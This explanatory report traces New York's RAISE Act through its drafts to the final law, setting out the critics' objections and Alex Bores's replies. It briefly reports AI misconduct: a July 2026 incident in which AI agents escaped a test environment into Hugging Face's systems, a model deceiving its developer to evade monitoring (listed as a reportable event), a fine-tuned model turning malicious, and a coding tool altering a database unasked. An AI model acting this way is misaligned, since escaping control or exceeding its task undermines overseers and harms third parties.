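# Critics of Alex Bores's RAISE Act and his replies to them

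## What did the RAISE Act require, and who objected to it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that requires companies that train frontier models, the most powerful AI models, to publish a plan for managing the gravest risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the State Assembly, wrote it, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Trade groups, investors, policy analysts and others objected to it, and Bores publicly answered many of them. The text kept changing during the debate, so an objection that applied to the March 2025 bill may not apply to the final law.

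Bores holds a master's degree in machine learning. He spent several years at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and then worked at startups, one of which used AI models to help banks fight money laundering. He gave his reason for the bill in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an October 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer. In 2023, leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Bores said they failed to honor the spirit of those commitments by skipping the right safety checks and releasing models without public safety cards, where developers report a model's risks and test results. He blamed commercial pressure, saying that a company with a quarterly profit target to meet or a funding round to close has an "extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut". He wanted a legal minimum that would bind every competitor.

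Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, similarly argued that many large companies had promised safety plans but no law held them to it. The legislature was milder in the findings that open the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). It acknowledged that the major developers already published safety plans as an industry practice, and complained only that some developers gave too little information or gave it inconsistently.

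### Drafts, passage and the governor's changes

Bores said he consulted the companies before introducing the bill, though the exchanges were private and this is only his account. He recalled giving the top AI developers an early draft about a year before the October 2025 article and a second in December 2024. He told Transformer that some groups responded with "very substantive engagement" while others sent no comments. He singled out California venture capital groups, which he said declined to trade edits and later spent money to kill the bill.

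Bores's Assembly bill, A6453, had the same text as Gounardes's S6953, according to the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*. When Gounardes introduced his bill on March 27, 2025, its four main requirements were that a company write a safety plan, have an outside party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flagged risks. The Senate amended the bill on June 3 and June 9, before the vote, according to the action log in PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The June 9 text has neither the outside review nor the protection for employees.

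MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) explained that the audit rule had raised worries about cost and effectiveness. California's AI policy working group recommended third-party audits within days of the New York vote, which made the timing awkward. Bores also gave up a section on whistleblowers, and said his office believed that New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct it addressed. That section would have protected contractors and unpaid advisors as well as staff, and any fine for retaliation, up to $10,000 per employee, would have gone to the person who suffered it.

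Both chambers passed the bill on June 12, 2025, the Senate by 58 votes to 1. Two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were among the cosponsors.

In New York, a bill's wording can change after both chambers pass it. By long custom, lawmakers hold a bill until the governor asks for it, which can take until the end of the year. The governor can then negotiate changes with legislative leaders and the sponsor, sign the original bill, and leave the leaders to introduce a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that makes the changes. No law requires the legislature to pass the second bill, but according to MultiState, no legislature has reneged. Hochul has used chapter amendments on about one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors.

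The RAISE Act reached Hochul on December 9, 2025, and she signed it ten days later. Her signing memo objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill appeared on January 6, 2026, and passed its second chamber on March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Hochul signed the amending bill on March 27, and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* lists it as chapter 96.

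Accounts written that winter need to be read with some care. From December to March the enacted law was the June 2025 bill, with fines of up to $30 million. But the sponsors' press release from the day of signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), already gave the terms of the agreed amendment, including a top fine of $3 million. The June text was also due to take effect on the ninetieth day after signing. By a simple count that was March 19, 2026, about a week before Hochul signed the amendment that moved the date to 2027.

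### The three versions compared

The table is based on official texts from the New York State Senate. The March column comes from the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as Gounardes introduced it, and the June column comes from the June 9 reprint. The information on the final act comes from the Senate's copy of A9449, the identical Assembly version of the bill that Hochul signed in March 2026.

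| | March 2025 bill | June 2025 bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large developers: over $100 million in total compute cost for frontier models, at least one of which cost over $5 million | Large developers: at least one frontier model and over $100 million in total compute cost | Frontier developers: a model above 10²⁶ operations. Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
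| Safety plan | In place and published, with redactions, before release; yearly review | Same | Published plan that a large developer must follow; yearly review |
| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None | None, but large developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reporting | Attorney general, within 72 hours | Attorney general and homeland security division, within 72 hours | New state office, within 72 hours; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
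| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation | No clause | No clause |
| Maximum fines | 5% of total compute cost, then 15% for repeat violations | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both 2025 bills used a compute threshold to define a frontier model, which had to take more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. A model could also qualify through knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gains similar abilities at lower cost. The June bill counted a distilled model only if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. It also limited "compute cost" to the final training run, which leaves out experiments and abandoned attempts.

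The RAISE Act covered "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through the model acting more or less on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The June version of the bill narrowed the developer's responsibility for what other people do with a model. Under the March version, a developer was responsible if it had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June version required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct be foreseeable, and that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

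The 2025 bills barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. Accounts of this ban were often less precise than the text. Transformer described the ban as depending on a company's own tests, and MultiState described it as depending on the developer's own determination that a model was too dangerous, but the bills contain neither condition.

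Between March and June, the bill's maximum fines rose for developers that had spent less than $200 million on computing and fell for those that had spent more. The March bill capped fines at 5 percent of computing spending for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. At $200 million of spending, those caps equal the June caps of $10 million and $30 million. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation was $50 million under the March bill and $10 million under the June version.

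The final act repealed all this and replaced it with a text based largely on SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring transparency from frontier developers. Training cost no longer matters. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must have a safety plan, now called a "frontier AI framework". A company that uses a great deal of computing but has little revenue is therefore exempt from the stricter requirements. Transformer had named Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as the sort of company that the earlier spending test would cover. The main penalty clause also applies only to the large companies, so it sets no fine for smaller frontier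 developers that fail to meet their duties.

The act no longer contains the release ban, the duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, or the attorney general's express power to seek injunctions. A large developer must still keep the commitments in its own published plan, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not.

The final act replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk." It lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident and added a third route to harm, a model that evades the control of its developer or user. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but applied it to fewer events. The June bill required a developer to report the theft of a model's parameters if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, while the final act requires a report only if the theft results in death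 or bodily injury. The final act also added one reportable event, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law firm Cooley wrote in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the result "closely tracks" California's law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise wrote that the act harmonizes with existing rules. The sponsors stressed the differences. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also has a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers pay for the office, and it can write further rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and renew it every two years.

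That office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, and DIGIT has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Nobody has yet had to comply with any version of the duties in the table, except perhaps during those few days in March.

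### Critics and supporters

NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, trade associations for technology companies, called on Hochul to veto the bill. Andreessen Horowitz was the main opponent among venture capital firms, and it backs the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that campaigned against the act. Open-source advocates objected on behalf of people who release or build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Policy analysts also objected, including those at the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that criticized the June 2025 bill in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. So did Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the handful of developers that the bill was likely to cover.

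Transformer reported that the act's supporters included labor groups, startups, investors and prominent AI experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It also cited polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the legislation.

### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes soon tried to restore some of what the negotiations had removed. In May 2026 he introduced two bills in the New York State Senate. *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) would provide for third-party verification of compliance, and the other bill would set minimum standards for large developers' safety plans. At the end of October he and Assembly Member Jordan Wright went much further with S10731, the "RAISE Act 2.0".

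The new bill would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The return to a spending test is meant to catch well-funded companies that have no public product yet, the same companies that the revenue threshold lets through. They would have to:

- submit to independent examiners, whom the state would license, to evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments;
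- report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether models are speeding up the development of their successors;
- report within 72 hours any significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.

DIGIT could limit the computing a developer used for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. No earlier version of the act gave the state power over computing. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, which might mean restricting a model's deployment in New York.

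The sponsors argued that recent incidents had shown the need for stronger oversight. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, cited a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Snyder told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated had only a few days and limited access to company information, and he used this to argue for examiners with legal standing.

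S10731 was still a proposal when StateScoop described it on November 6, 2026. It belongs to the legislature's 2025–2026 session, so unless both chambers pass it before the end of December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when the existing act takes effect.

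## Would the act burden startups, slow innovation or discourage open models?

Much of the opposition in the spring of 2025 was economic. Critics feared that safety duties would burden small companies more than large ones, delay new models and deter developers from releasing models openly. The main letters date from May and June 2025, some before and some after the June 9 amendments, and some of their complaints concern clauses that those amendments removed.

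Eight trade associations and policy groups, including NetChoice, and one individual signatory made the broadest case. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, they told legislative leaders that pre-release rules are a barrier to entry because young companies have less money and fewer staff to handle compliance before they have sold anything. They also argued that fixed requirements are a poor fit for AI development, in which developers improve models by testing and revising them quickly. They said New York had more than 2,000 AI startups, including 35 "unicorns" (private companies worth over $1 billion), and listed drug discovery, personalized teaching and city planning as examples of the work at risk.

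On May 29, about thirty venture investors, including Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures and Ron Conway of SV Angel, sent the leaders a letter, which Empire Report published as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). They objected mainly to the annual outside audit. They wrote that there were few qualified auditors, so the rule would create a bottleneck and give an "emerging and unproven auditing industry" power over product development. They argued that startups, unlike large corporations, could not absorb the delay, and that talent and capital would move to other states.

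Both letters were about the March bill. The June 9 text came eleven days after the investors' letter and had no audit requirement. It also no longer tied fines to spending on computing, a link the coalition had called a penalty on the resources behind research. The coalition had also warned that developers might need the state's approval before releasing a model, but no version of the bill required that.

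Critics continued to object that the act would burden startups after the audit requirement was removed. On June 18 Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, said that several newly passed bills, including the RAISE Act, would impose "heavy compliance burdens on businesses, especially startups and smaller companies". Whether that was true of the RAISE Act depends on which companies it covered.

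### Which companies the thresholds catch

Bores's main answer was the $100 million threshold. In *The RAISE Act*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Nathan Labenz from about May 2025, he said he chose a figure that would exclude startups because critics had complained that earlier AI bills would cover them. He thought his bill would cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more.

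The investors' own figures support him. They counted more than 2,000 AI startups in the city and more than $27 billion in funding for its AI companies since 2019, an average of roughly $13.5 million per startup for all expenses. A few companies have raised far more, but the typical one could not spend $100 million on training.

Opponents replied that startups would reach the act's threshold over time. The lobbying group American Innovators Network told New Yorkers in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that "every startup will eventually be covered", because the costs add up over a company's life and include all its research. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, told Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that a startup might build a couple of $25 million models a year, and that its total spending would eventually make it a large developer.

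The table tests these claims on three companies, one of them in two variants, using the June 2025 text from the New York State Senate and the final wording in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Each company is assumed to offer its models in New York.

| Company | June 2025 bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Startup that fine-tunes an open model for $2 million | Not covered | Not covered |
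| Startup with four $25 million models that it trained without distillation | Not covered, however many it trains | Covered only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations on one model |
| Startup with four $25 million models that it distilled from a frontier model | Not covered at exactly $100 million; covered above that | Covered only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations on one model |
| Lab with one $150 million training run above 10²⁶ operations | Covered in full | Short transparency reports and incident reports; heavier duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |

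The first startup's $2 million of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, is far below every threshold in the June bill. Its position is slightly less clear under the final act, which counts both the original training and the fine-tuning towards a model's computing. Cooley therefore advised companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. But the act defines a frontier developer by the computing that the company itself has used, and $2 million buys only a small fraction of 10²⁶ operations. Davis Wright Tremaine also reads the act as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

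The June text supports Bores's account of the startup with four models. Only spending on frontier models counted toward the $100 million. A $25 million model could qualify as one only if it was distilled from a model that met the ordinary definition, which required a computing cost above $100 million for a single model. Four such distilled models would cost exactly $100 million, and the bill required "over" that amount, so a fifth would make the startup a large developer. At two models a year, that would happen in the third year.

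Bores confirmed Perault's point that the costs accumulated without a time limit, but Perault wrongly assumed that every model counted. His worry was still partly valid for companies that distill frontier models. The American Innovators Network's claim about research costs was wrong for the June bill, which counted only the final training run of each frontier model.

Bores also misstated details of the bill. He repeatedly spoke of "10^26 parameters", when the bill counted training operations. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and no model has anywhere near that many. He also told Labenz that a distilled model counted only if it cost at least $5 million. Under the March text, which was current when they spoke, a large developer needed at least one frontier model that cost more than $5 million, but cheaper distilled models then counted toward the total too. The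 June amendments changed the bill to match his description.

### Does a rule for a few companies entrench them?

The thresholds do not answer Perault's deeper objection. He called the short list of covered companies, which supporters offered as a reassurance, "the thing we fear most". In his view, lawmakers who write a rule for five, ten or fifteen companies have accepted that only those companies will build the most advanced models. The cost of computing and the difficulty of getting data already keep newcomers out, and regulation adds another hurdle. He compared the likely result to telecommunications, where a few closely supervised companies once dominated the market, and argued that monopolies innovate slowly.

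Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in this because it makes money by backing challengers. Perault acknowledged this, saying that the firm cannot invest in startups in a market closed to new frontier developers.

Labenz thought the concentration would happen anyway. He said that when he asked people to name the world's top AI companies, they sometimes listed only three and never more than ten. Perault agreed that the natural barriers were real but asked why a state would want to add to them.

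A duty that falls only on the leading companies does not raise costs for smaller rivals below the threshold, and might even give them a slight advantage. But a challenger that crosses the threshold takes on the same duties as Google, probably with far less revenue. How much that matters depends on how compliance costs compare with the $100 million the challenger has just spent on computing. Perault did not estimate those costs. The March bill also had a rule specifically for newcomers, which required a company to write and publish a safety plan before starting the training run that would make it a large developer. The June text dropped this rule.

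Perault preferred a revenue threshold because a company with large sales can set aside some of the money for compliance. He cited a technical colleague who had told him that every model costs $100 million to build. If that is right, a training-cost test could not separate small companies from large ones. As a claim about all models, it conflicts with Perault's own example of $25 million models and with the roughly $6 million that Labenz recalled the Chinese company DeepSeek reporting for its V3 model. It is more persuasive for frontier models, because a startup competing there may well spend $100 million on training before it sells much.

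The critics largely got their way on this point. The amendment replaced the spending test with SB 53's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If the lab in the table has little revenue, it must now publish a short report with each new model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. A company that already puts this in a model card has nothing more to publish. Perault had proposed a basic fact sheet with items such as a model's training data cutoff date, so for companies of this size his proposal differs little from the final act.

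### Would the act slow development?

Bores's case for the bill implied that it would slow some releases. His op-ed *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, written while the June bill awaited the governor's decision, described a company that spends six months on safety testing and loses customers to a rival that spends three. The company cuts its testing to three months for its next model, then to two, then to one. A law that stops this decline keeps some models off the market longer than competition would. Bores considered that extra time the purpose of the bill, though the coalition thought it would harm innovation. The June bill let companies design their own tests, so it did not set the length of the delay.

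The same reasoning explains the exemption for universities. The coalition objected that the bill exempted Empire AI, a research consortium of New York universities, and asked why lawmakers would exempt any model if models were inherently dangerous. Bores told Labenz that academic researchers do not face the same commercial temptation to skip a safety plan. He describes their incentives fairly, but a dangerous model would do the same damage no matter who trained it.

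### Evidence from other regulations

Bores argued in his op-ed that regulation need not drive companies away, writing that "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware" after New York adopted cybersecurity requirements for financial institutions in 2017 and passed the SHIELD Act, a data-security law, in 2019. As he described them, both require companies to set up security programs, document them and report breaches.

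This is good evidence against a general exodus, but it is less relevant to startups. Large banks can afford compliance departments, so they might stay in New York even if the rules made it harder for new companies to compete. By Bores's account, the SHIELD Act applies to any business that handles New Yorkers' information, so a company could not escape it by moving. The RAISE Act likewise covers models deployed in New York wherever the developer is based. To avoid it, a company would have to keep its models out of the state, which is a much larger sacrifice than moving an office.

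The comparison to cybersecurity laws also fits the final act better than it fits the June bill Bores was defending. That bill would have banned unreasonably risky releases, and his description of the cybersecurity laws includes no similar ban.

In August 2025, after Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers agreed to follow the European Union's AI Code of Practice, the act's two sponsors published a joint response, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes, 2025). They said the agreement showed it "was always a lie" that leading developers could not follow such rules. The signatures are evidence against that claim, at least for the companies that signed. They are little evidence of what compliance costs, because a company signs before it has done most of the work, and companies that find a code unworkable are the least likely to sign. Microsoft's ability to comply also does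 not show that a new company could.

California's SB 53 should eventually provide better evidence than either comparison, because the final act copies most of its duties. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so companies covered by both laws will have had a year of practice when New York's begins. In *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey reviewed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois for the American Enterprise Institute. He called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI is a conservative think tank, so his support makes it harder to call the final act heavy-handed. But his conclusion is a policy judgment, and measuring the burden would require figures on what companies have spent on SB 53 and on any models they have held back from California. His conclusion also does not vindicate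 the June bill, which had a release ban that SB 53 lacks.

The act requires DIGIT to publish a list of the large developers that register, so after January 1, 2027, anyone will be able to compare the number of companies listed with Bores's estimate.

### Open models

The thresholds are a weaker answer to the objection about open models, because the companies that release the largest ones may well be above them. The investors had claimed that the bill would make it nearly impossible for individual developers and small teams to release open models, which was wrong for anyone who had not spent $100 million. The AI Alliance (2025), which described itself as representing model providers, developers, academics and nonprofits, had a better argument. On June 10, a day after the last amendments, it objected to a test of what developers could "reasonably foresee and prevent", a phrase that closely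 follows the bill's June wording.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people decide how to use it. The Alliance argued that the developer could not guard against every malicious use and would face legal risk if it tried and failed, so the bill would amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. The Alliance also said startups would suffer even though the bill did not cover them, because they build on models that larger companies give away. Developers might forbid New York companies to use their models, and those companies would then have to pay for a closed model or use an outdated one.

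Bores had already told Labenz that the bill was neutral between open and closed models and asked a company only to consider the risks of the release method it chose. A closed model lets its developer monitor use or limit powerful features to trusted customers, while an open model helps outside researchers. Bores found it odd that companies asked for a risk-based approach and then wanted regulators to "evaluate everything in its context except open source". He also asked whether any capability should never be public, such as detailed help in making a powerful biological weapon. He argued that anyone who says yes has accepted that some models should stay closed.

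Labenz called this position intellectually honest but said a neutral rule would still make open releases harder. Meta could train a model to refuse dangerous requests and publish a safety filter alongside it, but could not stop people from training away the refusals or leaving out the filter. He imagined Meta finishing a new version of Llama, its family of open models, in 2026 and being unable to show convincingly that the risk of releasing it was reasonable. Meta would then have to solve an unsolved technical problem or keep the model closed.

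Such changes can cost little. In an experiment Labenz mentioned earlier in the interview, a research team he had helped fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code for about $25, and the model became malicious in areas unrelated to code. The team used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where the company can see and restrict what customers do, but the developer of an open model has no such control.

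Labenz was right that the bill would restrict open models more than closed ones, and Bores mostly defended that effect. The bill was supposed to prevent any release that would create an unreasonable risk of mass death, and it would prevent more open releases because open developers have fewer ways to reduce the risk. Bores added that no product then available seemed to reach that level, and that companies' boards would want to avoid causing 100 deaths. On that view, "de facto ban" was an exaggeration in 2025, but it would have become more accurate as open models grew more capable. Labenz thought models that could meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon were one or two generations away.

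The bill's text did not fully support two of Bores's reassurances. He said he was leaving companies to declare a level of unacceptable capability rather than setting a specific one himself. But the bill did set a standard, an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could sue a company for breaching it. He also said developers did not have to consider cyber risk, since that danger already existed. But a cyberattack that a model carried out largely on its own could have met the bill's definition of critical harm, and the final act lists cyberattacks by name.

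Bores promised to change the law if it began to close down open development, saying "We don't wanna shut down that ecosystem". The final act dropped the release ban, so most of the Alliance's case no longer applies. A large developer must describe how it protects "unreleased" model weights, but it has no duty to control a model after publishing it. Some of the imbalance remains because a large developer must follow its own published plan, so one that releases open models has to avoid promising safeguards that other people can remove.

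The Alliance also called the number of training operations "a bad proxy for actual risk", because smaller, more efficient models already compete with the largest ones. Bores had partly anticipated this with the distillation clause, which he told Labenz was largely a response to DeepSeek and was meant to catch capable models that cost relatively little to train. The final act has no such clause, so the objection is stronger now than when the Alliance made it. The objection is a reason to think that the act misses some dangerous models, but it doesn't support the claim that the act burdens harmless small ones.

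The American Innovators Network drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend, arguing that more efficient training would bring more small organizations under the act. Both effects are possible. Better training methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so capable models can fall below the act's threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10²⁶ operations. Under the June bill, a company had to spend $100 million to be covered, however cheap computing became. The final act has no minimum cost, so more small companies are likely to become frontier developers as prices fall, although those with modest revenue will have only the lighter duties.

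## Were the act's duties too vague, its penalties too harsh or its benefits unproven?

Some critics objected to the duties themselves, regardless of how few companies had to meet them. They were mostly criticizing the June 2025 bill, which required "appropriate" safeguards and banned releases that created an "unreasonable" risk, but defined neither word.

### Vague duties

Five days after the vote, NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, sent Hochul a *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025). He objected to the phrases "unreasonable risk", "reasonably foreseeable", "reasonable protections" and "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". He argued that a general-purpose model has almost endless uses, so a developer could not predict every misuse or know in advance whether it was breaking the law.

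In the June text, "reasonably foreseeable" appeared only in the clause on harm done by other people, where it protected developers by limiting their responsibility. But developers also had to describe how they would test whether a model "could be misused", so they still had to make some predictions.

The other phrases set what lawyers call a reasonableness standard. A law can give drivers a rule, such as a speed limit, or a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Under a standard, a court decides afterward what a careful person would have done in the same position. It typically weighs how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it. People learn roughly what the standard requires as courts decide cases, but the first companies subject to it have no earlier decisions to follow.

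Bores told Labenz that the reasonable-person standard was well established in law, but admitted that this was a "totally unsatisfying answer". He added that people want a law to be specific but also want it to keep up with AI, where the right precautions may change within six months. In his op-ed, Bores pointed out that New York already requires companies that handle consumer data to take "reasonable" security measures, and that the attorney general sues those that do not.

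The data-security law shows that courts and companies can work with the word "reasonable", but the word is easier to apply there because security specialists already agree on many basic precautions. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, argued in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025) that no such consensus existed on preventing critical harm from AI. He warned that judges with little training in the subject would make the first decisions, and that later courts might feel bound by their mistakes. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) that standards work better than rules in some respects when nobody yet knows the best precautions. A detailed rule written in 2025 could also have locked in a mistake.

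Labenz gave Bores an example of how hard the standard would be to apply. If a pandemic kills 10 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one amounts to an expected 100 deaths, the number in the bill's definition of critical harm. Labenz doubted that anyone could give that level of assurance about a model, partly because tests may not reveal everything it can do. The bill did not say how likely a disaster had to be before the risk became unreasonable.

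Bores often described a clearer duty than the one he had written. He told Labenz that companies would largely "grade their own homework", and his op-ed described a ban on releasing models that a company's "own tests" found too dangerous. A company could tell from its own results whether it was breaking such a ban. Under the bill's text, a company whose tests found nothing could still break the law if a court later judged the release unreasonable. NetChoice's complaint was therefore a stronger objection to the bill than to Bores's description of it.

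The Reason Foundation objected that the bill's vagueness gave power to the attorney general, because the legislature had provided no examples or thresholds for an unreasonable risk. But the attorney general could only choose whom to sue and press companies to settle. A court would decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The foundation also expected agencies to make rules under the bill, which gave no agency that power, and misstated the casualty threshold as 100 million people instead of 100.

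The foundation's worry about executive power fits the final act better, because DIGIT can write further rules. However, DIGIT has no power to decide which models are too risky to release.

Hochul accepted much of the complaint about vagueness. She said the agreed changes would include "standardized criteria" for safety plans, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). The final act lists ten topics that a large developer's plan must cover. The act still requires some judgments, such as whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". However, a developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk has a defense if it acted reasonably and in good faith.

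### Jack Clark's objections

Criticism from Anthropic was more awkward for Bores, because the company had openly supported AI regulation. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that after the bill passed in June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had given feedback on it and still had "some concerns". Bores replied that Anthropic had repeatedly stressed urgent threats to public safety, but that these seemed "surprisingly absent" from Clark's thread. He called parts of the thread misleading but offered to discuss the bill directly. The University of Pittsburgh's *User 37843151*, an archive of Bores's posts, includes several of these replies.

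| Clark's objection | Bores's reply on X | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Key definitions were too broad or unclear to comply with | No direct reply | Dropped the ban on unreasonable risk and narrowed the definition of an incident |
| 72 hours was too short, and companies would report too much | Financial companies have the same deadline for cyber incidents, and the first report can be short | Kept 72 hours but for fewer kinds of incident |
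| A company might get no chance to fix a deficient safety plan before enforcement | A right to cure would make enforcement "effectively toothless" | Added no right to cure |
| Minor technical violations could bring multimillion-dollar fines, a real risk to smaller companies | Courts typically keep maximum fines for severe violations, and the bill covered only companies spending over $100 million | Cut the maximum fines by 90% |

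Bores was right that the report itself would be short. The June bill required the incident's date, the reason it qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, showed in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) that two sentences could be enough.

Deciding which incidents to report would have been harder. One category of reportable incident was a model acting "other than at the request of a user", and Labenz suspected this was already happening often. He mentioned a friend whose AI coding tool had changed a database in ways the friend had not intended. Bores replied that an incident counted only if it increased the risk of critical harm. He said a janitor glimpsing code on an unlocked computer would not qualify, but China stealing the code would.

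That condition answers much of Clark's complaint about breadth. Companies were still likely to over-report some cases, because they risked a large fine for not reporting a doubtful case and little for reporting one unnecessarily. The comparison with finance is also imperfect, since a company can usually recognize a break-in more easily than an increased risk of disaster.

Clark was right that the same maximum fine applied to every duty, including record-keeping. But the June 9 amendment added a requirement, absent from the June 3 text, that penalties be "determined based on severity of the violation". Bores could have quoted that wording, but he cited the usual practice of courts instead. For a company that had just passed $100 million in computing costs, the maximum first fine was about a tenth of that spending. That is a serious sum, but a court that followed the bill would not impose it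 for a clerical error.

A right to cure gives a company a set period to fix a violation after the state points it out, without paying a penalty. The attorney general was the bill's only enforcer, so with such a right a company could have ignored its duties until the attorney general noticed. A right to cure would be a poor way to deal with a dangerous release, which might cause harm before anyone corrected it. Clark had raised the issue about deficient safety plans, where a short delay matters less. A right to cure limited to paperwork would have met his concern without adding much risk.

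Clark also wanted state laws to focus narrowly on transparency, which is close to what the final act does. Anthropic did not oppose all state AI laws. That same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on them "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

A year later, Anthropic wanted more than transparency. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reported that the company asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, and not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one. This position was closer to Bores's March bill, which included outside audits, though Clark may still have been right about the drafting of the June bill.

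### Responsibility for other people's misuse

Hedger also argued that the bill blamed developers for their users' crimes. He wrote that we do not hold a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company when a criminal uses a word processor to write a fraudulent letter. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), another technology trade group, likewise said that the bill would expose developers to lawsuits over harm they had neither caused nor intended.

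The June bill did not make developers compensate victims. Only the attorney general could sue under it, for a penalty or a court order, and only if the developer had broken one of its own duties, such as the duty to have appropriate safeguards. A developer could break that duty before anyone was hurt. If someone used a model to kill 100 people despite reasonable safeguards, the deaths alone would not have made the developer liable. The bill also let a developer argue that someone else was responsible.

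A developer still had to consider likely misuse by others when it judged whether a release was too risky. The comparison with cars does not rule out such a duty, since a carmaker can be responsible for selling a car with defective brakes even though it is not responsible for every speeding driver. Under the June bill, a similar question was whether a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented the harm. Victims could also sue under other laws, which the bill left in place, and they might have cited a violation as evidence of carelessness.

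CCIA also claimed the bill would "ban standard safeguards" that developers use to manage legal risk. This seems to refer to a clause in the New York State Senate's June 3 text that voided contracts shifting a developer's liability under the act to its customers. The June 9 text had no such clause, and CCIA issued its statement on June 17.

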